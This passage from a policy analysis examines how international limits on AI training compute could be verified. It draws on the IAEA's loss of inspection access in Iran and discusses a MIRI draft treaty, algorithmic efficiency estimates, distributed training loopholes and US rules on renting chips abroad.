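The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the next year. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying two sets of rules that had given inspectors more than their basic rights. The first, the Additional Protocol, had let the IAEA visit places that Iran had not declared as nuclear sites. The second had required Iran to report a new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one, while the older rule requires a report only about six months before nuclear material arrives. Iran also shut inspectors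 out of the workshops where it made and tested centrifuges.

The IAEA still hoped to reconstruct what it had missed, because cameras in the workshops kept recording. But in June 2021 an incident at a workshop in Karaj damaged some of the equipment, and data were lost. Iran let the agency install new cameras there in December, but the IAEA (2022) could not rule out production in the meantime. It could no longer recover the full record of centrifuge parts, though the remaining recordings would have let it check whether Iran's own figures were consistent.

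In June 2022, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it would remove the monitoring equipment installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. Its letter, which the IAEA quoted in a report, covered 27 cameras and a device that continuously measured enrichment at the main plant at Natanz. According to The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors had only three or four weeks before they lost "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where equipment and material are. Grossi also warned that Iran could make centrifuges and move them to unknown places. The IAEA (2025) later concluded that it would never be able to restore its record of how many centrifuges Iran had made and still held.

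The inspectors still knew much about the uranium itself. About 40 cameras stayed in place because Iran had accepted them under its ordinary safeguards agreement, which is separate from the deal, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Inspectors kept visiting declared sites almost daily, where they could measure the uranium and its enrichment. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, and inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of it.

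The attacks ended this as well. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) reports that the IAEA then declared it had also lost its knowledge of Iran's nuclear material. Inspectors had measured the quantity and the enrichment level at the same plants, so they lost track of both at once.

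| What inspectors followed | When they lost it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge production and total number | February 2021 to June 2022 | The IAEA says it cannot rebuild the record |
| Undeclared places | February 2021 | No wider access |
| Quantity and enrichment of uranium | June 2025 | Last estimate dates from 13 June 2025 |
| Bushehr power plant | Interrupted, then resumed | Inspectors visited in recent months |

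Which kinds of access inspectors lost first depended on their legal basis. The workshop monitoring and the Additional Protocol both rested on commitments beyond Iran's basic agreement, and Iran dropped them together. Uranium measurement rested on the basic agreement and continued for four more years, although the same agency did both jobs. Designers of compute limits could likewise put the stock ceiling and the run cap under separate agreements, so that a state that left one would still have to honour the other. Separate agreements would not have helped in June 2025, when a war cut off all access at once.

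### Where things stand in 2026

Iran and the IAEA agreed on a way to resume inspections in September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. In June, inspectors got back into Bushehr, a power plant on the coast. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), published that month, says that the agency could not verify the size of the uranium stock, the number of centrifuges, or whether Iran had stopped enriching. The June 2025 strikes had left 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities unaffected. Ten of those 13 are outside Bushehr, and inspectors could not get into them either, so bomb damage alone does not explain the loss of access.

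A chip registry could list a data centre that no inspector had ever visited. This has happened with a declared nuclear site. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

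Satellite images remained available because they did not depend on Iran's consent. The IAEA saw regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium, but the images could not show what the vehicles carried.

In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board that no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning, and accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while it faces the threat of American attack.

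### Was the breach open enough?

A defender of single inspectorates could reply that detection worked in the Iranian case. Iran announced most of what it did, the IAEA reported it every quarter, and everyone knew when the cameras were shut off. On this view, the governments failed to respond in time, and a second, independent inspectorate would have told them nothing new.

The reply is right that shutting out inspectors is itself visible, and Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat refusal to cooperate as a violation. An agreement on chips should do the same and set a fixed number of days after which lost access counts as a breach. Otherwise governments can spend years debating what the loss of access means.

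The IAEA knows that it lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops, but it doesn't know how many machines they made afterwards or where those machines went. An open breach of access can therefore hide a secret breach of the limits. The damage also lasts after the dispute ends. In 2022 the Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, quoted Grossi as warning that "no one can go into an agreement without knowing what your baseline is". If inspectors lost track of chips for two years, a new ceiling would have to begin with another search for them.

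Openness also helps only if there is time to act on what it reveals. By late 2024 Iran could enrich enough uranium for a weapon in two weeks or less, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*. It would still have needed several months or more than a year to build a warhead and fit it to a missile. An owner who expelled inspectors from 50,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 23 days, and the model would probably need far less work before use than enriched uranium does.

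### Two rival verifiers or one joint body

In the MIRI draft, a joint agency under the US-China council inspects sites, and each country also checks the other with its own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues included the intelligence checks because the two governments don't trust each other, and each must be able to verify compliance to its own satisfaction.

Rival verifiers are more independent than a joint body in one important way, because China gains from exposing an American violation and the US government cannot order Chinese analysts to keep quiet. But neither country has a reason to expose itself, so two rival verifiers provide only one check on each country.

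| Who breaks the limits | Joint agency | US intelligence | Chinese intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government | Can report, but the US can veto a surprise inspection | Stays silent | Looks for it |
| The Chinese government | Can report, but China can veto a surprise inspection | Looks for it | Stays silent |
| A company hiding from its own government | Looks for it | Looks for it | Looks for it |
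| A third country | Looks for it | Looks for it, perhaps less keenly in an ally | Looks for it, perhaps less keenly in an ally |

Under the draft, an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP, so either can stop it. This works well if the two inspectors err independently, but if the US government controls the American inspector, only the Chinese inspector protects against a bad American run.

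The draft does the opposite for surprise inspections, because either country can block one. If each member of the council supported a justified request nine times in ten, the council would approve 81% of them. If the suspected site belonged to a member's own government, approval could drop to almost zero. A better rule would let either country start an inspection alone, up to a yearly limit to prevent harassment.

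Rival verifiers can also fail together deliberately. If both governments wanted to exceed the limits, each might overlook the other's violations to protect its own. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could trust the United States to watch China and China to watch the United States. That trust would be misplaced if both rivals wanted to break the rules. A third verifier outside both alliances would make such a bargain harder to hide.

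A joint agency can persuade others more easily than a rival state can. A rival's accusation may be propaganda, and the rival may refuse to publish its evidence for fear of exposing a spy. Inspectors from a neutral body can describe what they saw. Still, states have relied on their own intelligence with some success. Lamberth and Scharre point out that SALT I, SALT II and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, all Cold War agreements, depended on it instead of formal inspections. They add that states are reluctant to admit inspectors because the openness that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses to an enemy.

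Iran now says that the United States and Israel used the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, according to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. Iran also claims that the $20 million reward could turn inspectors into American spies. Whether or not these charges are fair, a government that suspects a joint body's inspectors of spying for another country may expel them. National intelligence work can therefore end joint inspections, so an assessor should not treat the two as fully independent.

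National intelligence can do much of the checking for a stock ceiling, because satellites can find a large hidden data centre without anyone's permission. Enforcing a run cap on declared chips requires someone inside the building, or a device that the owner cannot tamper with. A designer could therefore rely mainly on national intelligence to search for hidden sites and on joint inspectors to monitor declared ones. A government that corrupted the inspectors would still have to hide any undeclared chips from its rival's satellites. If it expelled the inspectors, the satellites could show that a declared data centre was still running but not what it was computing.

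## Checking what better algorithms do to each limit

Even if the chip registry is complete and every inspector is honest, both limits can weaken as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. A company that uses 9×10^23 FLOP to train a model obeys the run cap in the MIRI draft, whether the model is as good as last year's or much better. Someone with sixteen H100s in a garage likewise obeys the stock ceiling, however capable a model those chips can train. Inspectors would find no violation or concealment in either case.

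Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, which took the same amount of training computation as GPT-3, released in 2020, but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A device that counted FLOP during training would have shown the same total for both models.

Researchers describe better algorithms as raising effective compute, which is the actual FLOP multiplied by the gain in efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares the result to a larger stock of hardware. If efficiency triples, sixteen chips can do the work of 48, and a cap of 10^24 FLOP allows what used to take 3×10^24. One discovery loosens both limits by the same factor at once, which makes it a common-cause failure, though usually a slow one. It also shortens breakout time. Ten thousand H100s need 117 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency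 tripled each year, after two years they could train an equally capable model in 13 days.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

The usual estimate of past gains from better algorithms, which the MIRI draft also cites, is 3× a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from a scaling law, a formula that uses a model's size and amount of training data to predict how well it guesses the next piece of text. It lets the effective values of both inputs grow over time and fits the growth rates to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The computation needed for a fixed error rate halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×).

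The method assumes that all developers had equally good algorithms and data at any one time. Parker Whitfill, a researcher, argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low. One of the paper's authors conceded in Epoch AI's newsletter that the objection might be devastating.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. They combined results from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and related it to the FLOP of the training run, F:

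C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability, C, rises with computation, F, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. C therefore stays the same if ln F falls by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, each year, which means F falls by a factor of about 6.

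The estimate of k is based on only twelve models. The first two Llama families give 5× and 4×, and the third gives 20×. Across all three, the confidence intervals run from 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues also found a faster rate, about 9×, when they tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones.

The highest figures are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft. Scher measured how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model fell. For each of several scores on a combined test index, he drew a trend line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had each set a new low for the computation used to reach that score. The median line falls by 16× a year, and an average with weights he chose himself gives about 60×. His overall guess for the following year was 20×, with an 80% range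 of 2× to 200×.

The lines for individual scores ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year. A reader commented on Scher's post that this spread suggested the method was unreliable, and that developers may tune newer models to popular tests, which would exaggerate the gain. But the two made similar forecasts. Both started from a September 2025 DeepSeek model trained with 3.8×10^24 FLOP and predicted the least computation that would achieve nearly the same score a year later. Scher forecast 1.9×10^23 FLOP, a 20× reduction, and the reader forecast 3×10^23 FLOP, a 13× reduction.

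*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) includes an estimate based on prices. The price of achieving a fixed score on tests of science, mathematics and programming has been falling, partly because chips provide about 1.3× more computation per dollar each year. Excluding the improvement in chips, the remaining gain is about 3× a year for open-weight models.

| Source | What the estimate follows | Gain per year | Range |
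|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | FLOP of the main run for a fixed error rate | 3× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training FLOP for a fixed score, among the most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | Training FLOP to match an existing model | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI | All training FLOP (one author's best guess) | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Price of running a model at a fixed score, without chip improvements | 3× | Depends strongly on the score |

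### Why the estimates differ

Matching an existing model is usually easier than building a better one. A developer who is catching up knows the goal is reachable and can use the existing model to produce training data or distil it, which means training a smaller model to imitate it. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the model it imitated with about 3% of the training computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, while Scher included them because developers who are catching up will use distillation.

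If a treaty stopped all large training runs, developers could still catch up with the best existing models at something like Scher's rates. Beyond that level they would have no stronger model to imitate, so the slower estimates would fit better. An assessor worried about the spread of abilities that today's best models already have should therefore use the higher rates. For limits meant to prevent a superintelligence, which nobody has built, the 3× and 6× figures are a more natural starting point.

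The measured gain from better algorithms also depends on the choice of target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses a study that found a 44-fold fall in the computation needed to match AlexNet, an early image recognition system. If the target is easy, early models can reach it with a little more computation, and better algorithms seem unimportant. They seem to explain nearly all the progress when the target is so hard that early models might need impossible amounts of computation.

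Much of the gain may not come from algorithms. Epoch AI's newsletter compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If training efficiency had improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's training would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. The newsletter suggests better training data as one explanation.

The other explanation is that some methods help more in larger runs. The newsletter describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. If that trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient, but the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so this is a very long extrapolation. If it is roughly right, a cap on training runs would protect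 better than the yearly rates suggest, because it would keep developers away from the scale where such methods help most.

Other recent evidence also suggests that a fixed cap might hold back some abilities for years and others hardly at all. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best test scores attainable with a given amount of computing in the main training run. They estimated these maximum scores from older models and checked them against newer ones. On four of six tests, the old maximums still held almost exactly, but in mathematics the attainable score kept rising.

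*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress among the most capable models mainly to computation, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in the paper's data. Efficiency improvements shared by all developers totaled only 7.5×, but developers differed by up to 61× in the computation they needed for the same capability. At that extreme, one company could do with about 1.6×10^22 FLOP what another does with 10^24. A cap on training computation based on what a typical developer can achieve may therefore already be too high for the most efficient one.

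### How quickly the limits weaken

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after ln 100 / ln g years a run of 10^24 FLOP will match what 10^26 FLOP achieves today. The MIRI draft applies the same reasoning to hardware: the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor would have to shrink at the same rate to give the same assurance about the models people can train. The table shows both effects, starting from the draft's cap and its threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

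| Gain per year | Years until 10^24 FLOP matches 10^26 today | Equivalent of the 16-chip line after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 2.7 | 0.07 |
| 16× | 1.7 | 1.0 | under 0.01 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 0.3 | under 0.01 |

The lower rows depend on a very fast trend continuing for years, which is doubtful, especially once developers have caught up with the best existing models. Even in the top row, a single H100 would be too powerful to leave unmonitored after three years. The calculations also assume smooth progress. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A secret discovery of that size would weaken both limits before any agency could respond.

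### Lowering the cap or the ceiling

Governments can offset better algorithms by lowering the cap on training runs. If algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, the draft's cap would have to fall from 10^24 FLOP to about 3×10^23 after one year and 4×10^22 after three. The agency's head can make an urgent cut at once. A month's delay would do little harm, since algorithms gain about 9% in a month at 3× a year and 40% at 60×. A veto that blocked the cut for two years would do far more damage.

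Lowering the cap would mean more paperwork and more visits, because the threshold above which a run needs approval would have to fall too. With the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, sixteen H100s can train for about a week without approval. After three years of cuts at 3× a year, they could train for only six and a half hours. Each run above the threshold needs on-site approval, so the agency would need many more inspectors or a way to approve routine work in bulk. If the agency lowered only the cap, it would fall to the approval threshold after 4.2 years.

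Lowering the stock ceiling means dealing with hardware that people already own. A cut from 16 to 8 H100-equivalents would offset less than eight months of algorithmic progress at 3× a year, and about three months at 16×. At the faster rate, the new ceiling would be out of date before the end of the 120 days allowed for moving chips into monitored buildings.

Each cut also brings in more owners and smaller clusters, which are harder for inspectors to find. If the line fell 3× a year, in less than five years it would reach the speed of one high-end gaming card from 2022, about a twelfth of an H100's. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider doing so morally undesirable.

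Lowering a ceiling on the total stock would burden chip owners even more. After two years of algorithms improving 3× a year, the ceiling of 3,200 H100s that gives a year's breakout time for 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 360, so owners at the limit would have to give up or switch off almost nine-tenths of their chips.

Designers could write a schedule into the agreement that lowers both limits by a fixed factor each year unless the council agrees to stop. Under a consensus rule, one government could then no longer use its veto to keep an outdated cap in force. A safety margin also helps, but for less time than it might seem. If the cap starts ten times lower than necessary, the margin lasts 2.1 years when algorithms improve 3× a year and ten months when they improve 16× a year.

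### Whether scarce hardware slows research

A stock ceiling could slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it, if researchers with fewer chips make fewer discoveries. A run cap alone does much less to slow that progress. A company with 50,000 declared H100s and no limit except the cap could complete more than 400 runs of just under 10^22 FLOP every day, and a ban on large runs might free more chips for such experiments. With a ceiling of 3,200 H100s in total, it could complete about 27 a day.

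Researchers at leading companies say they need large experiments. Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good in small tests and fail in large ones. Epoch AI says that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time. By this account, the run cap also slows research, because it forbids the largest tests. The ceiling on chip stocks goes further, because it limits how many tests of any size a developer can run.

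A forum comment on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* makes a stronger claim, that most clever innovations would never have happened if computation had not become cheaper. The commenter thinks researchers find good methods mostly by trial and error, and shortages push them into small adjustments with no lasting value. The comment gives no measurements to support this counterfactual argument.

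Epoch AI notes in its newsletter that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training computation. Better data may explain this, and improving data doesn't take many chips. DeepSeek also came close to matching OpenAI's o1 within months and used less training computation, though it may have relied partly on distillation. Neither case shows how fast progress would have been with more hardware.

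The newsletter's author leans towards thinking that shortages of computation would hold research back considerably, but calls the evidence shaky and lists the question as one still to study. An assessor can give a ceiling on the total stock some credit for slowing research, but should not rely on a particular amount. The ceiling in the MIRI draft deserves less credit because it leaves declared chips unlimited, and the agreement depends on rules about research instead.

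### Restricting the research itself

Article VIII of the draft prohibits or controls work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, including methods for training across scattered small clusters and the design of more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal as long as it does not advance general abilities. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

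Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But they argue that capabilities come from both computation and algorithms, so a treaty that limited only computation would let progress continue through algorithms. They expect that without research limits, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They also want the rules to cover other approaches to AI that might need few chips or no specialised ones.

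Even a partly effective ban would help. If it halved the pace of progress, so that efficiency improved 6× every two years instead of every year, it would be 5.1 years instead of 2.6 before a run of 10^24 FLOP could match a run of 10^26 FLOP today. Both limits would last twice as long without any new inspections of hardware.

Critics can object that the ban would cover a very large number of people. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of top AI companies at about 5,000, but they estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A few researchers working on a different approach with ordinary computers would be very hard to detect, and no one could withdraw a useful method once its inventor had published it.

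The law is also uncertain. American law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. A 1979 court case could have tested whether this violates free speech, but the government dropped it before the Supreme Court could rule. Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily, as they did for certain genetic experiments after the 1975 Asilomar conference, but they were responding to dangers they took seriously themselves.

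If most of the gain comes from better training data, the ban would have to cover people who select and clean data for lawful products. A company that prepares medical texts for a diagnostic system might learn something that also reduces the compute needed to train a general model. The draft's definition of AI methods includes data selection and generation, but inspectors would struggle to tell which improvements would also help general models.

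The research rules would add a third layer of protection for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. These runs may use only methods on an approved list, so inspectors could stop one that used a powerful new algorithm even if it stayed under the cap. Under the draft, the agency would also test models trained in this range, which would help it notice progress that the ban had failed to prevent. Anyone training on sixteen undeclared chips would avoid both checks.

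Otherwise the ban matters mainly because both limits depend on it. It does not help find hidden chips or count FLOP, and if it fails, both limits become ineffective together. Suppose there is a 20% chance, an invented figure, that secret research makes both limits obsolete within three years. Then the chance of both failing in that period would be at least 20%, even with perfect chip counts and perfect monitoring of declared sites, unless the agency noticed the new methods in time and lowered the limits.

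The approved list would work better as a separate check if different people enforced it. In the draft, the inspectors who approve a run also review its code, so one corrupt or careless team could let through both an excessive FLOP total and a forbidden method. If the agency's existing research controls division sent its own specialists to review the code and reported directly to both governments, a violation would have to get past two teams.

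## Finding what falls between the two limits

Better algorithms can weaken both limits without anyone breaking a rule, and so can activities that neither rule describes. An assessor can find these activities by changing one term at a time in the wording of each limit. Each limit specifies a quantity, a boundary within which inspectors add it up, and who must obey it. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors add up operations within one training run and chips within one cluster. If an actor can work outside one of these boundaries and still build the same model, there is a gap between the two limits.

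| What a limit or law covers | What may fall outside it |
|---|---|
| Chips in one cluster | Many small clusters that work on one model |
| Chips an actor owns | Chips it rents, often in another country |
| Operations in one training run | Experiments, data generation and heavy use of finished models |
| The developer of a model | The owner of the chips that trained it |

For each gap, the assessor asks whether changing one of the limits would close it, and what the changed limit would depend on. If the changed limit relies on the chip registry, it fails whenever the registry fails.

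### Many small clusters

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Robi Rahman of MIRI found that very large training runs are feasible on clusters too small to need registration under the MIRI draft. The draft already forbade such runs, because its definition of a cluster includes any chips that work together on a task. But inspectors who found one small cluster would struggle to prove that it was part of a larger one, as MIRI acknowledges in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

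The original definition measured a cluster only by its speed. In April 2026 MIRI added a memory test, so owners must also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total of sixteen H100s at 80 gigabytes each. The results of the two tests can differ because some chips have much more memory than an H100 for the same speed. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes, so an owner could keep sixteen of them unregistered under the speed test alone, but only nine with the memory test added.

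MIRI estimates that the new test nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a model as large as today's leading ones and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. The estimates come from a simulation that extends published experiments to scales nobody has tried, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

The extra sites probably matter more than the extra cost. A state that badly wants a forbidden model could pay twice as much for it, but every site needs people to install and maintain the machines. Suppose 400 people know about the original operation and each has an independent 0.1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is then 33%, and with five times as many people it rises to 86%. The increase would be smaller if one security service chose and watched all of them.

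Both limits use the same definition of a cluster, so one flaw in that definition created a loophole in both, and one edit narrowed both loopholes. The shared definition made the repair easy, but the next flaw in it will probably affect both limits too.

The stock ceiling could cover more of what falls between the two limits if it applied to all the unregistered chips an owner has, not just those in one place. Governments would then need to know who buys even small numbers of chips, but the draft asks only for reasonable efforts to monitor such sales. Front companies could still split purchases among themselves to stay under the ceiling.

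MIRI's researchers disagree slightly about how safe the repaired draft is. The April post argues that the first search for chips, protection for whistleblowers and surprise inspections make a secret operation highly unlikely to succeed. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers describes the costs as unappealing to an evader but not prohibitive, and says rules would need countermeasures such as chip tracking and whistleblower programmes. Both can be right if the countermeasures work. But most of them depend on the chip count, and several hundred thousand chips are already missing from sellers' records.

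### Sceptics and defenders of compute thresholds

Some critics doubt that any repair to the definition can last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls an argument by Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, the strongest sceptical position in the literature. Mueller holds that the computing behind AI is "just distributed computing", so governing it as a general capability would require controlling all such computing, which he considers unrealistic at best.

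Mueller's argument is strongest against attempts to govern every use of AI. A cap on very large runs needs less control, because it can succeed by making a secret run slow, expensive and visible to many people. But the paper warns that within a decade governments could lose the ability to detect the largest runs if training across separate sites keeps improving. It also cites doubts by Ramiah and colleagues about restricting the links between chips. Those doubts apply to the MIRI draft, which lets inspectors use slow cables to confine a declared cluster to permitted work.

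A developer could also divide one run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below a reporting threshold, much as a money launderer divides a large deposit among several banks. Researchers call this compute structuring. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes it as difficult to detect unless cloud companies share information about their customers. Seferis and Fist are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, and propose a detection method based on what cloud companies can realistically observe.

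Much of this disagreement depends on cooperation, which a government could require. It could make cloud companies report large customers to one office, which would add up each customer's use. This would extend the run cap to divided runs on commercial clouds, but it would do nothing about hidden chips that no cloud company operates.

Other defenders point to how developers behave now. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that governments can easily track data centres that use several gigawatts of power, and that companies are still building them. Developers do sometimes train one model across several sites, as Google DeepMind did for its first Gemini model, but an owner who declares all the sites can do this openly.

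Thresholds also have an advantage over testing. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* observes that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen in existing ones. A regulator cannot test for a danger it hasn't thought of, but it can estimate a run's FLOP before it starts.

The defenders therefore have the better case where companies train on commercial clouds or in very large buildings, and the sceptics where a state owns undeclared chips, accepts higher costs and controls its own witnesses.

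### Computing power rented across borders

A ceiling on the chips a company owns does not limit the chips it rents. A company that owned 3,200 H100s would need a year for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but if it rented 50,000 more and could link them all, it would need 22 days. The provider might have declared every chip and broken no rule. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors monitor declared sites regardless of who rents the chips, so this gap exists mainly when the provider's country has not joined. The gap is much larger under a ceiling that counts chips by owner.

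The United States ran into this problem when it tried to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, which could not buy the chips but could legally rent remote access to them abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on this kind of access, and the rule has been in force since 19 November. BIS (2026) says it should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

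Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, and companies from Macau and a list of other countries. That list includes Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

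The unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts as 15,840 units, and the threshold equals about 758 H100s, rounded to 750 or 760 in published conversions. Under the report's usual assumptions, that many H100s would finish 10^24 FLOP in 15 days and 10^26 FLOP in a little over four years. If the threshold were a ceiling on rented chips, the breakout time would be long for the 10^26 FLOP run and almost zero for a run at the MIRI cap.

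The rule addresses several weaknesses in the MIRI draft. It counts capacity at separate sites together if the operators have linked the sites into one pool. It also applies after delivery, so an operator that later starts renting installed chips to a Chinese company needs authorisation. Operators that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Suppliers must also obtain information about how a data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knew about the restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This resembles the MIRI draft's rule that owners must switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot determine, because both rules count missing information against the party that could have provided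 it.

BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. In the first five countries, buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports each sale monthly, including the product, quantity, final destination and ultimate parent companies. Those reports could help build a chip registry.

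#### How much computing the rule could affect

The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026. The estimate is rough, since ChinaTalk had put the share above a third in April and revised it after building a new model. It puts the rented share of computing power that could train the most advanced models at about a third, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

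Most of this capacity appears to be in a few places. Of the foreign computing that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, about 94% is in three data centres in Johor, Malaysia. The true share is probably lower, because trackers find large sites more easily than small ones, but inspectors could still check a great deal by visiting those three sites. Malaysia could supply a second record. The Vanguard USA reports that the country's trade minister has promised to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

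In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of rented computing that the rule actually stops sets back China's supply of computing for advanced models by a bit more than a month as of the end of 2028. Stopping half would set it back somewhat over five months. The delay in what Chinese models can do would probably be shorter, because developers can learn from existing models.

#### Weak points in the rental rule

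ChinaTalk reports that the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent chips in Virginia. This is probably because export law governs chips that leave the country or change hands abroad, and a chip in Virginia has done neither. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify the point.

Another exception covers computing that a company uses only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. The operator of the two largest Johor sites earns 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Applying the exception correctly requires a way to tell whether chips are being used for recommendation or training. A limit on how many chips a customer may rent therefore depends on chip-use verification, as the run cap does.

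The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over such sales, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* reports that the House has passed such a bill, but a court could strike down the rule before the bill becomes law.

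Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told the Hindustan Times that the rule's effect will depend on enforcement, and that customer checks need not cost data centres much. Intermediaries that hide the real user would still be a problem, as the accusations against Megaspeed suggest.

A treaty could close most of this gap by extending the stock ceiling to all the chips an actor can use, whether it owns or rents them. Inspectors would then need customer records from data-centre operators as well as the registry. The two sources would be partly independent, because a registry error about who owns a chip would not affect the operator's record of who rents it. But if the operator had never declared the site, both records would be missing.

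### Computation outside single training runs

A data centre with 50,000 H100s performs about 4.3×10^24 FLOP a day, more than four times the MIRI cap on a training run. Its owner could use all of that compute every day without any run exceeding the cap. Some of it would serve customers, but the rest could improve the next model.

Experiments are one use of the computation that the cap on training runs leaves free. A company can test thousands of ideas in small runs and apply what it learns in a larger run that the cap permits. Some of the efficiency gains from the previous section come from these experiments.

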